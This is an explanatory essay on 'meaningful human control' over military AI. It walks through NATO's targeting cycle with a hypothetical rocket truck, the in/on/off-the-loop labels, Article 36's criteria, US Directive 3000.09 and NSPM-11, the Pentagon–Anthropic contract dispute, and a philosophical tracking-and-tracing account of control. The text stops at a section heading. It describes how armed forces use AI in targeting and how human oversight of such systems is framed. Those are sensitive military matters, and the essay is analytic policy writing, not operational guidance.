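# Meaningful human control as a design requirement for military AI

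## How targets are chosen and where AI enters the process

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to direct it and answer for it. Many states, lawyers and engineers think it should govern attacks that armed forces carry out with artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagree about what it involves and whether anyone can build a targeting system that meets it. Campaigners brought the phrase into diplomacy in the 2010s because they were worried about weapons that fire without a person's approval. Armed forces now also use AI to search drone video, keep lists of possible targets and compare plans, so a person may approve an attack based on information that came almost entirely from software.

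### Weapons that select and software that advises

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a person switches the weapon on, its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and it strikes when those signals match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the particular object that the weapon hits, and probably will not know beforehand exactly where or when it will strike.

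A weapon can fit the definition without using AI. Landmines fit it, and so do the guns that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a warship. A drone that steers itself but leaves the choice of target to a pilot does not. According to the ICRC, weapons that fit the definition are now used mostly against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. The ICRC also says armed forces are interested in using them against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place.

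A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people information, target nominations or courses of action (candidate plans that a commander can compare), while a person formally decides. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that armed forces have had such software for decades. The older kind follows fixed rules, so the same fuel level and speed for an aircraft always produce the same estimated range. The newer kind learns patterns from large amounts of data, and its users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang are also wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps the person using it, when in many cases it seems to weaken that person's role.

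The same recognition software can be part of a decision-support system, where it draws a box around a truck on an officer's screen, or part of an autonomous weapon system, where its output directly triggers the release of a missile.

### What the law asks of an attacker

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a canvas-covered truck beside a farmhouse, some way behind the front, and intelligence officers suspect the truck is carrying rockets. Whether anyone may lawfully attack it depends mainly on three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. These rules apply whether or not the attacker uses AI.

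Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A truck is ordinarily a civilian object. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), it becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A farmer's truck carrying rockets would probably meet this test, but it may become a civilian object again within an hour if the crew unloads the rockets and returns the truck to the farmer.

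If commanders are unsure whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) requires them to presume that it is not. The United States entered a reservation on this point. It recognises no presumption of this kind in customary law, and argues that such a presumption might require more certainty than combat allows.

Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If a family is in the farmhouse, somebody has to weigh their lives against the military advantage of destroying the enemy's rockets, and the law gives no formula for doing so.

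The duty to take precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or if the expected civilian harm becomes excessive. "Feasible" means practicable, given the circumstances and the information reasonably available at the time.

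The ICRC gives two reasons why these duties fall on people. The first is that states and armed groups are abstractions, so the law can operate only through human decisions, and some of its rules expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A commander who uses a machine keeps the duty and remains answerable for the result. The second is that the judgments the law requires depend on context and values. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief remains protected from attack if the motive is private profit but is a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts if the aim is to help the enemy, even though a camera would record the same movements in both cases.

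The first reason is hard to dispute. The second is partly a claim about what machines can recognise, and the ICRC accepts that machines may carry out some of the technical tasks. Much of the argument over meaningful human control is about how much a commander must know about each strike, and neither reason settles that question.

### From the commander's aims to the strike

The targeting cycle is the sequence of steps a military follows to set objectives, find and approve targets, attack them, and assess the results. NATO divides it into six phases. In practice, the phases overlap and run in both directions, according to *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

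Phase one begins before the drone takes off. The North Atlantic Council, made up of NATO's member states, approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies. The joint force commander, who runs the operation, turns the political aims into military objectives and sets limits, including limits on civilian harm. So people have decided that rocket supplies are worth attacking before anybody has seen this truck. Software can help with early warning, run simulations and compare courses of action, but the council and the commander set the aims.

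In phase two, target development, analysts open a file on the truck. They study the enemy's rocket supply as a system and work out which parts of it matter, which can take months. They also compare the drone's pictures with intercepted calls and earlier flights, and check whether the intelligence is reliable. A Target Validation Board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the commander or a delegate, then decides whether striking the truck would serve the objectives and be lawful. The board may put the truck on the target list or on a list of targets with restrictions. If the canvas turns out to cover a mobile clinic, the truck belongs on the no-strike list.

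AI has entered the cycle largely through this intelligence work, which by Ekelhof's estimate makes up 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Recognition software can pick the truck out of hours of video, link it to earlier sightings and nominate it as a target. Part of AI's appeal is the number of targets it can help produce. Ekelhof warned that NATO forces could run out of prepared targets within the first days or weeks of a war, and would then have to react to targets as they appeared. Some forces now "bank" targets in advance. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, describes Israeli databases that use AI to track and update thousands of them. NATO has bought a version of Maven Smart System from the US company Palantir. DefenseScoop, a defence news site, reported plans to use it for intelligence, targeting and planning, with large language models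 among its tools. NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June.

In phase three, staff consider what the force could do about the truck. They work out which weapon, and how many, would have the effect they want, which is called weaponeering, and estimate the harm to the farmhouse and anyone inside it. Automated tools for both tasks were in service when Ekelhof wrote. Newer systems can also gather online information about where civilians are and recommend a weapon that would spare them, which the ICRC considers a real potential benefit if the data are good. The staff then send the commander a recommendation with a damage figure that is still an estimate, however precisely it is stated.

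In phase four, advisers present the targets, and the commander approves the truck, rejects it, or suspends the decision if the intelligence is insufficient. Approval puts the truck on the joint prioritized target list, which is a formal order to engage. Software can rank targets and match them to available aircraft, so it may well have influenced the sequence in which the commander sees them.

In phase five, the work moves to the land, sea, air or special forces command that will carry out the attack. Its planners repeat the earlier steps in more detail, then follow a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. The drone crew finds the truck again and fixes its coordinates. They track it, keeping it identified and monitoring civilian movement around it. AI can help them follow the truck when it drives under trees or joins other traffic. At the "target" step, staff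 recheck the restrictions and the damage estimate, and whoever holds engagement authority gives final approval. The commander can delegate that authority to a lower level.

An autonomous weapon system would also enter the process at this stage, and it would change the order of events. In the ICRC's view, the attack then starts when the weapon is activated. The commander has to judge at that moment every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, because no one will decide later whether to strike this particular truck.

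In phase six, staff assess the damage, look for civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again. Image-analysis software can compare pictures from before and after the strike. It is much harder to tell whether the loss of one truck has hurt the enemy's rocket supply, and the answer feeds back into phase one.

This process is deliberate targeting. If the drone had come across the truck by surprise, NATO would call the process dynamic targeting, and staff would have to finish developing, validating and prioritising the target during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. The truck may leave sooner. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) use the term "dwell time" for how long a target is likely to stay in one place, and count targets that are both fleeting and critical among the hardest a force faces. Software that saves twenty minutes is most useful in these cases, when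 people also have the least time to check it.

Ekelhof concludes that target selection happens across several phases, much of it long before anyone uses a weapon, and that the debate should focus more on autonomous targeting than on autonomous weapons. This is persuasive for a target that has gone through the full cycle. It is less persuasive for a missile heading towards a ship, where there is no elaborate process to examine, and Ekelhof excludes self-defence from the analysis for that reason. Careful work in phases one to four also does not remove the difficulty with a weapon that makes the last selection itself, because the staff may have approved a type of vehicle without knowing which one the weapon will hit.

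### In, on and off the loop

Three common labels describe the human role in this process. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot carry out an attack until that person approves it. A person is "on the loop" if the system can attack by itself while that person supervises and can stop it. People are "off the loop" (or "out of the loop") if the system attacks and nobody supervises it or can step in.

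In the truck example, an officer in the loop might see a red box around the truck, the word "launcher" and a score of 91 per cent, and have fifteen seconds to press yes or no. Nobody has told the officer that the drone filmed a family loading furniture into the truck an hour earlier. A second officer, also in the loop, might have three hours of video, a lawyer on the line and another drone to send in for a closer look, and only this officer is in a position to find out about the furniture.

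"On the loop" covers just as wide a range. A supervisor may be watching one weapon or forty, and a stop button is of little use if the warning appears two seconds before impact. An "off the loop" commander might release a weapon for twenty minutes over a closed military road, with a target profile that fits only a heavy tracked launcher. The commander cannot recall the weapon and does not know which vehicle will trigger it, but may still have a better idea of what it could hit than the first officer had of what was in the truck.

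A single approval can also cover many later actions. Ekelhof mentions aircraft whose defensive systems release flares and other countermeasures by themselves after the crew has flicked a "consent" switch at the start of the mission. Whether that crew is "in the loop" hardly matters for flares, but for the truck it would matter a good deal whether "yes" meant this vehicle now or any similar vehicle until nightfall. Labels like "in the loop" also usually describe only the last step before the weapon fires. An officer who presses yes in phase five may be approving a target that software nominated in phase two, with a damage estimate that other software produced in phase three.

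### The forum in Geneva and a confusing name

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapon systems in its Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, ahead of a Review Conference scheduled for November 2026. In a 2023 report, which the ICRC quotes, the group said that control is needed to uphold compliance with international humanitarian law, including distinction, proportionality and precautions. The group has discussed decision-support systems much less.

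"Article 36" has two meanings in this literature. One is a rule in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare comply with the law. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, explain why AI makes these reviews harder. A system that learns may change after the review, and its operators may find new uses for it, as happened when Project Maven, a US tool for analysing video, came to be used for targeting. The other Article 36 is a campaign group that took its name from the rule and brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use. The group also publishes commentary on the diplomacy, such as *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. A sentence about what "Article 36 proposed" almost certainly refers to the group rather than the treaty.

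## What "meaningful human control" means and why the wording is disputed

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of an argument about a British promise. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had discussed drones that report possible targets to a supervisor. The note described it as "only a small technical step" from there to drones that fire based on their own sensor data, and considered this entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) put the two statements side by side. It argued that human control had to mean more than setting some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, since somebody always does that, and asked the government to commit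 to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

Article 36 named three requirements and allowed that there might be more. The first, information, requires the operator and the planners to know enough about the target area, why a specific object has been identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. The second, action, requires a human operator to take a positive step to start the attack. The third, accountability, requires the people who assess the information and carry out the attack to answer for what happens.

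The officer who has fifteen seconds, a red box around the truck and a score of 91 per cent meets the second requirement by pressing yes. A court could perhaps also hold that officer to account. But the officer does not meet the first requirement, because he or she does not know why the software picked out this truck. Article 36 (2015) later made the same point in a briefing for members of parliament, which said that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

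The last two words of the original demand, "individual attacks", mattered to the group. It accepted that one attack may include several objects, such as a convoy of rocket trucks. In its view, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a timely assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. Other people soon dropped the two words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that speakers might mean control over weapon systems, over the critical functions of autonomous weapons, or over individual attacks. The difference matters because an army can test a weapon thoroughly, train its crews and store it securely, and still have nobody who knows what it is about to hit in a particular attack.

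### A new rule or a way of keeping the old ones

People disagree about what "meaningful human control" adds to existing law, which already requires distinction, proportionality and precautions. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, describes two views. Some people treat control as a principle of design and use that helps armed forces obey the existing rules, which are the same whether a soldier fires a rifle or a weapon selects its own target. Others take what the paper calls a "maximalist" position, that control is a separate requirement on a par with distinction and proportionality. In their view, a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be illegal.

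The two views lead to different conclusions about a hypothetical weapon that can distinguish fighters from civilians, and weigh expected harm, at least as well as a good commander. Someone who holds the first view would have no objection left, but a maximalist would still object, and Horowitz and Scharre list three concerns that might explain why.

The first concern is accountability. If the weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target, nobody may answer for it, because the people who built and launched it did not choose that target. Horowitz and Scharre cite the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War of 2003 and killed the pilots. The second is moral responsibility. Weighing civilian lives against military gain is a moral judgment, and some people think a human should make it even if a machine would reach the same answer. The third is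 controllability. A weapon may be lawful when it works and still be unsafe, because a single fault could make it attack many wrong targets.

The concerns about accountability and controllability are mostly about weapons failing, and ordinary rules could partly address them. States could require stricter testing and make the commander who activates a weapon liable for its errors, though it would be harsh to punish someone who could not have foreseen them. Only the concern about moral responsibility still applies to a weapon that never fails. Article 36 put this concern in legal terms. No formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so the law depends on people who argue over its terms and choose to comply when they could do otherwise. A machine that cannot choose to break the rule does not, in this sense, comply with it. An obvious objection is that civilians care more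 about surviving an attack than about whether a person or a machine judged the harm. Better data on how accurately machines recognise targets would not settle this disagreement.

Horowitz and Scharre do not choose between the two views. They start instead from the weapons that armed forces already use, on the ground that states will not adopt a definition that outlaws them. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have seconds to decide. At least thirty countries had defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a button press for each one. In all these cases, Horowitz and Scharre argue, people are in control, and they extract three components from them:

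1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

Several writers have used the same case to show what meaningful human control excludes. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets or the consequences.

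Horowitz and Scharre are much more critical of the standards proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose members included Article 36 staff. The committee wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to quickly suspend or abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody has had perfect awareness of a target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock.

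This is a good objection to the word "full", but a weaker one to requiring the ability to abort. A catapult crew cannot stop the stone, but they have already decided where it will land. A weapon that is still searching has not yet selected a target, so anything the crew learns after launch could still matter, and it matters more the longer the search lasts. Starting from present practice also makes today's level of control acceptable more or less by definition, when some of the critics wanted to question whether it is acceptable.

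### "Meaningful", "appropriate" and "effective"

The group Article 36 did not insist on the word "meaningful". Horowitz and Scharre quote a briefing in which it lists "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as words for the same or similar ideas. The choice of word has nonetheless turned out to matter in diplomacy.

"Meaningful" implies a minimum. Some control, like that of the person watching the light bulb, falls below it, and a weapon that offers nothing better fails the requirement. "Appropriate" implies that the amount of control should fit the situation, and the right amount may be small. For a ship's gun facing a missile, one decision to switch it on may be enough. "Effective" implies that the weapon does what its operator intends and stops when told to. A well-designed weapon could be under effective control in this sense even if the operator knew almost nothing about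 the people near the target.

In practice, the armed force that wants to use the weapon usually decides what is "appropriate". "Meaningful" is also open to interpretation, but it at least gives outsiders grounds to call a particular arrangement a sham.

### Whose control

Horowitz and Scharre give the example of soldiers storming a building. A senior commander sets the rules of engagement, a local commander authorises the mission, and the soldier coming through the door has a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. They consider all of these decisions significant and do not require any one person to have full knowledge of the situation. People may rely on what others have decided, provided that they do not trust blindly and that each answers for their own part.

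This is a fair description of how a force would handle the truck, which passes through a validation board, a weaponeering team, a legal adviser and a drone crew. But shared control can leave gaps. The board might approve the truck on Monday because it is carrying rockets, and the crew might confirm on Tuesday that it is the same truck without anyone asking whether the rockets are still in it. People can at least question one another about this. If software made one of the earlier judgments, holding whoever made it responsible would mean blaming a programmer or the official who bought the system, neither of whom knew about the truck.

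The "human" must also be someone with the authority to intervene. If a junior operator has a stop button but may not press it without a colonel's permission, the button gives nobody control when the colonel cannot be reached. Some writers prefer the term "meaningful human command", which shifts the emphasis from the operator to the officers who plan and order the attack.

### Control, judgment and oversight

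Control is the power to make something happen or to prevent it. Judgment is weighing whether to use that power, and should come first. Oversight is watching and correcting, and may begin only after something has gone wrong. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, an officer may see that a strike is a mistake but have no way to stop it.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case in which a human exercised judgment and the result was still bad. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan and had been in a firefight for twenty hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander about having made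 the decision and took responsibility for it.

The decision would probably pass all three of Horowitz and Scharre's tests. Ramos concludes from it that people should keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, since "AI computes; it does not judge", but also thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or in the open ocean. One firefight cannot show whether a machine would have done better, but this one shows that human judgment does not guarantee accuracy, so those who defend it need some other reason as well. One such reason, suggested by Ramos's conduct afterwards, is that a person understood the decision and answered for it at once.

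Governments freely mix the terms "control", "judgment", "oversight" and "involvement". The Cove, an Australian Army forum, lists several official wordings. A British defence publication of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Forty-two states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. The UN draft text combines two of the terms in "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

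"Involvement" is the weakest of these words because almost any contribution satisfies it. When Britain adopted the term, campaigners quoted in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the admission that some systems would be unacceptable but complained that the position lacked detail. Philosophers have looked beyond the wording and asked whether a system responds to the relevant human reasons, and whether its actions can be traced to a person who understands it and is responsible.

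### What the United States gains from its own wording

The American wording is slightly older than Article 36's. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This wording gives the United States flexibility. It requires the weapon's design to allow for human judgment, but does not specify when people must exercise that judgment or about which target. The directive separately requires the people who authorise or operate weapons to act with "appropriate care", as the Department of Defense summarised it. The level of judgment can also vary, so one decision to activate a weapon may be enough in some settings. The Pentagon can also approve a new weapon without first proving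 that it offers as much control as an old one.

The directive does not ban anything either. According to Lawfare, it identifies systems that need an extra senior review, though many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it forbids certain kinds of weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of that review in cases of "urgent military need". In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, so either no proposal had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, says the United States opposes the phrase partly because it fears that others might use it to scrutinise weapons it already has.

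The directive can reasonably be defended because, although the phrase at the top is vague, the requirements under it are fairly concrete. Horowitz and Scharre list some of them from the 2012 version: safeties in hardware and software, realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits, protection against tampering, and training. Engineers can work with these requirements more easily than with most statements in favour of meaningful human control.

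The list does not specify what a commander has to know before an attack. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the directive, conceded something similar in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019). He said the directive sets out a process for reviewing weapons but does not settle the department's policy on autonomy and human control, including whether a soldier should be in the loop or on it. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision and told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision was "not a major policy change". Scharre and Horowitz therefore worked on the rival wording as well as writing the best-known American analysis of "meaningful human control". That does not make their arguments wrong, but it may help to explain why they were so unwilling to rule out existing weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants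 a treaty, credited the revision with better design constraints and review requirements but criticised its definitions and terms.

The directive also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". That probably leaves out much of the decision-support software that now nominates targets.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon ninety days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued a new text by then, so the January 2023 version is the last one whose wording is certain. The memorandum gives only a hint of what might change. It does not mention human judgment. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which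 is closer to oversight than to judgment.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a hurried revision might weaken testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the existing rules to particular weapons, so outsiders would find it hard to tell how much difference a change in wording had made. Horowitz was less worried in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons whatever the directive said, and thought Congress could do more good by writing the central role of human judgment into law.

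The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so that same month. Its draft defence bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and attaches conditions to it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control. They must receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. NOTUS nevertheless reported that the bill does not explain what human judgment would look like. The draft does describe the system in detail, but it barely addresses what the operator should know or consider.

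### Whether vagueness helps

Some promoters of the phrase left it open on purpose. Roff and Moyes, in a paper for Article 36, treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needs collective definition, and the whole phrase as "a space for discussion and negotiation". Their argument, slightly expanded, is that many states already agree broadly that people must keep control, that a precise definition would drive some of them away, and that a shared phrase keeps them negotiating until they can work out the details. Horowitz and Scharre supply a further premise, that weapons and battlefields differ too much for a single fixed standard.

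Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the international consensus goes no further than a guiding principle formulated by the Geneva expert group, under which humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. A state can accept that principle and still hold a commander responsible for a strike over which the commander had very little control.

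The prediction that details would follow has proved only partly right, because the phrase has gained supporters faster than it has been defined. The British government moved from a bare promise to accepting that working definitions of autonomous weapons and of "human control" were "an essential first step" for the talks in 2017, and Article 36 welcomed the change in its *UK government* statement. Roff and Moyes proposed specific elements: predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, a chance to act in time, and mechanisms of accountability. But twelve years after Article 36's paper, forty-two states were still calling for "meaningful human control" while the United States, Britain and NATO each had a different formula.

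The strongest premise is that weapons and the settings in which they are used vary. A rule written for infantry in a stairwell would make little sense for a torpedo. But this variety supports a standard that people apply differently in different settings, and the law already has some of these. "Feasible" precautions vary with the circumstances, but the word has an accepted meaning, and lawyers can argue about whether a commander took them.

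Horowitz and Scharre make the opposing case. They warn that without a clear definition, the phrase may become "an empty platitude" that appears to resolve the problem, or may lead to bad policy if states build it into international agreements. Their argument depends partly on the claim that governments with opposite practices can all accept the same words, and Britain in 2013 is good evidence for this. It also depends on the claim that these governments will then feel less pressure to agree on anything firmer, which is less certain. Article 36 could embarrass the Ministry of Defence precisely because a minister had made a vague promise, and critics have less to use against a government that has promised nothing.

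The hardest claim to answer is that designers and reviewers need something they can test. Article 36 also made this claim, telling the British government that it could hardly review new weapons for the necessary human involvement without defining what was necessary. An engineer asked to make a targeting display "meaningful" cannot tell from the word whether fifteen seconds is enough time for a decision, or whether the display should show a family loading furniture. A ban would have the same problem. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. If states banned weapons in those terms, any doubt about what the phrase means would make it unclear which weapons were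 banned.

Leaving the phrase undefined was therefore a sensible way to start a negotiation, and Roff and Moyes never proposed leaving it that way permanently. An undefined phrase is much harder to defend in a treaty or a weapon specification.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, came into dispute with Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what the association calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. It blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI'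 into military hands*.

Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgment, but it permits weapons that select and engage targets by themselves once they have passed review. A defence official later told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. If the directive did require this, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have barely restricted the Pentagon. Since it does not, "any lawful use" allows such weapons, which Anthropic's condition ruled out. Both sides could therefore sincerely believe in human judgment and still disagree about the contract.

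They also disagreed about which humans should decide. The Pentagon has a strong argument that military authority runs through a chain of command under elected leaders, and that a supplier able to switch off a model during an operation would take control away from the commander who answers for it. NSPM-11 accordingly directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. But if the department decides for itself what level of judgment is appropriate, a contract may set the only limit that it cannot reinterpret alone. A contract does not remove every ambiguity, though. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

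Neither side's wording deals with the use of Claude that NOTUS describes. The model reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran, or about 42 an hour. If a person approved each attack, Anthropic's condition was met because no fully autonomous weapon was involved, and the Pentagon could say that a human was in the loop. The approvals were not necessarily cursory, even at that rate, because planners may have prepared many of the targets well in advance. Applying Article 36's test would require finding out what the approving officers knew about each target and why the software had suggested it.

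### An agreement without a text

The choice of words would matter just as much between rival powers. If two leaders held a summit and published no joint text, one government might announce that both had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, while the other might announce that both countries will keep AI under human control.

Someone who favours open wording could find this encouraging, because both rivals would have described human participation as a shared expectation, and other states could quote it back at them. But the two announcements do not match. "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", and the first announcement covers military decisions while the second covers AI in general. The officer who approves the truck as a target in fifteen seconds is involved in the decision, and arguably so is the general who released a weapon that morning to hunt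 for trucks until nightfall. It is hard to think of a military use of AI that would clearly break the first version, except one that nobody ordered. Without a text, outsiders also could not tell whether the two governments had accepted the same obligation, or whether either thought it had accepted one at all.

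## Control as responsiveness to human reasons, and how to test for it

Deciding whether an officer who is "involved" in a strike also controls it requires an account of what control is. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers one that many engineers have since tried to build on. It holds that people control a system if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and if at least one person understands the system and can see that they are responsible for what it does.

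### Why they start from free will

Philosophers have asked how much control people need over their actions to be fairly blamed for them. Incompatibilists think that nobody can be responsible for an action that ordinary causes fully explain. Some conclude that such causes can't fully explain human choices, and others that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Compatibilists think a person can be responsible for a fully caused action if it came about in the right way.

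Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose compatibilism because it allows people to be responsible for actions that involve machines. If responsibility required a power that only humans have, handing a decision to a machine might automatically end responsibility for it. If nobody were ever responsible, no weapon design could change that. A compatibilist can judge responsibility by looking at the process that led to an action, and there is no obvious reason why that process cannot include software.

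Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed their two conditions from a theory that the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza published in 1998. The first condition is that the process behind an action must respond to reasons. This condition is not met when an agoraphobic sees someone in trouble in the street and knows that helping is right, but still cannot go outside. The second is that the process must be the person's own. Someone who was brainwashed can reasonably say that a decision was not theirs. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter cannot blame the coin for the result, because they chose to rely on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and the people around it as one large decision process, and they call the first condition tracking and the second tracing.

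### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature in this sense, because it rises and falls with the heat of the room and does not respond to humidity.

Getting the right answer is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe someone who watches a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, leaves to make coffee, and comes back to see Federer win. Rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win this year's match, so the viewer's belief is true, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if he had lost. The philosopher Robert Nozick therefore asked what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. For a system that looks for children near a target,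 this gives two conditions:

- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report them.

A high score on familiar pictures does not show that software responds to the relevant human reasons. In one experiment, a classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Software that finds rocket trucks could similarly have learned to recognise canvas covers, and nobody would notice until it mistook a farmer's covered truck for a rocket truck.

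A targeting system has to track both the facts and the reasons people have for acting on them. If an officer wants to hit a truck because it carries rockets, and the rockets are then removed, the system should stop treating the truck as a target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work with probabilities and say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

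### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but the driver's responsibility for it traces back to the earlier choice to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems that many people design, maintain and use. At least one of those people must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

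One example is an airline pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the aircraft will allow the right action in an emergency, but depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics to do most of the checking. If one of them fails, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check. These duties are partly meant to prevent accidents, because someone who understands the risks and expects to answer for them has the means and a motive to act early.

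The person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on can fail both tests. The shots depend on the bulb, whatever the person believes about the target. If a school bus took the truck's place and the bulb still lit up, the person would still press. The person also does not know what the weapon can do, so its actions cannot be traced back to that person.

The tests apply to the whole system, however, so someone other than the person at the button may pass them. Suppose an officer has connected the bulb to an excellent sensor, understands its limits and accepts responsibility for every shot. The system might then be under meaningful human control, even though the person at the button contributes nothing to that control. Under the Delft account, the positive human step that Article 36 required to start each attack is therefore neither sufficient nor, in principle, necessary.

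### Passing one test and failing the other

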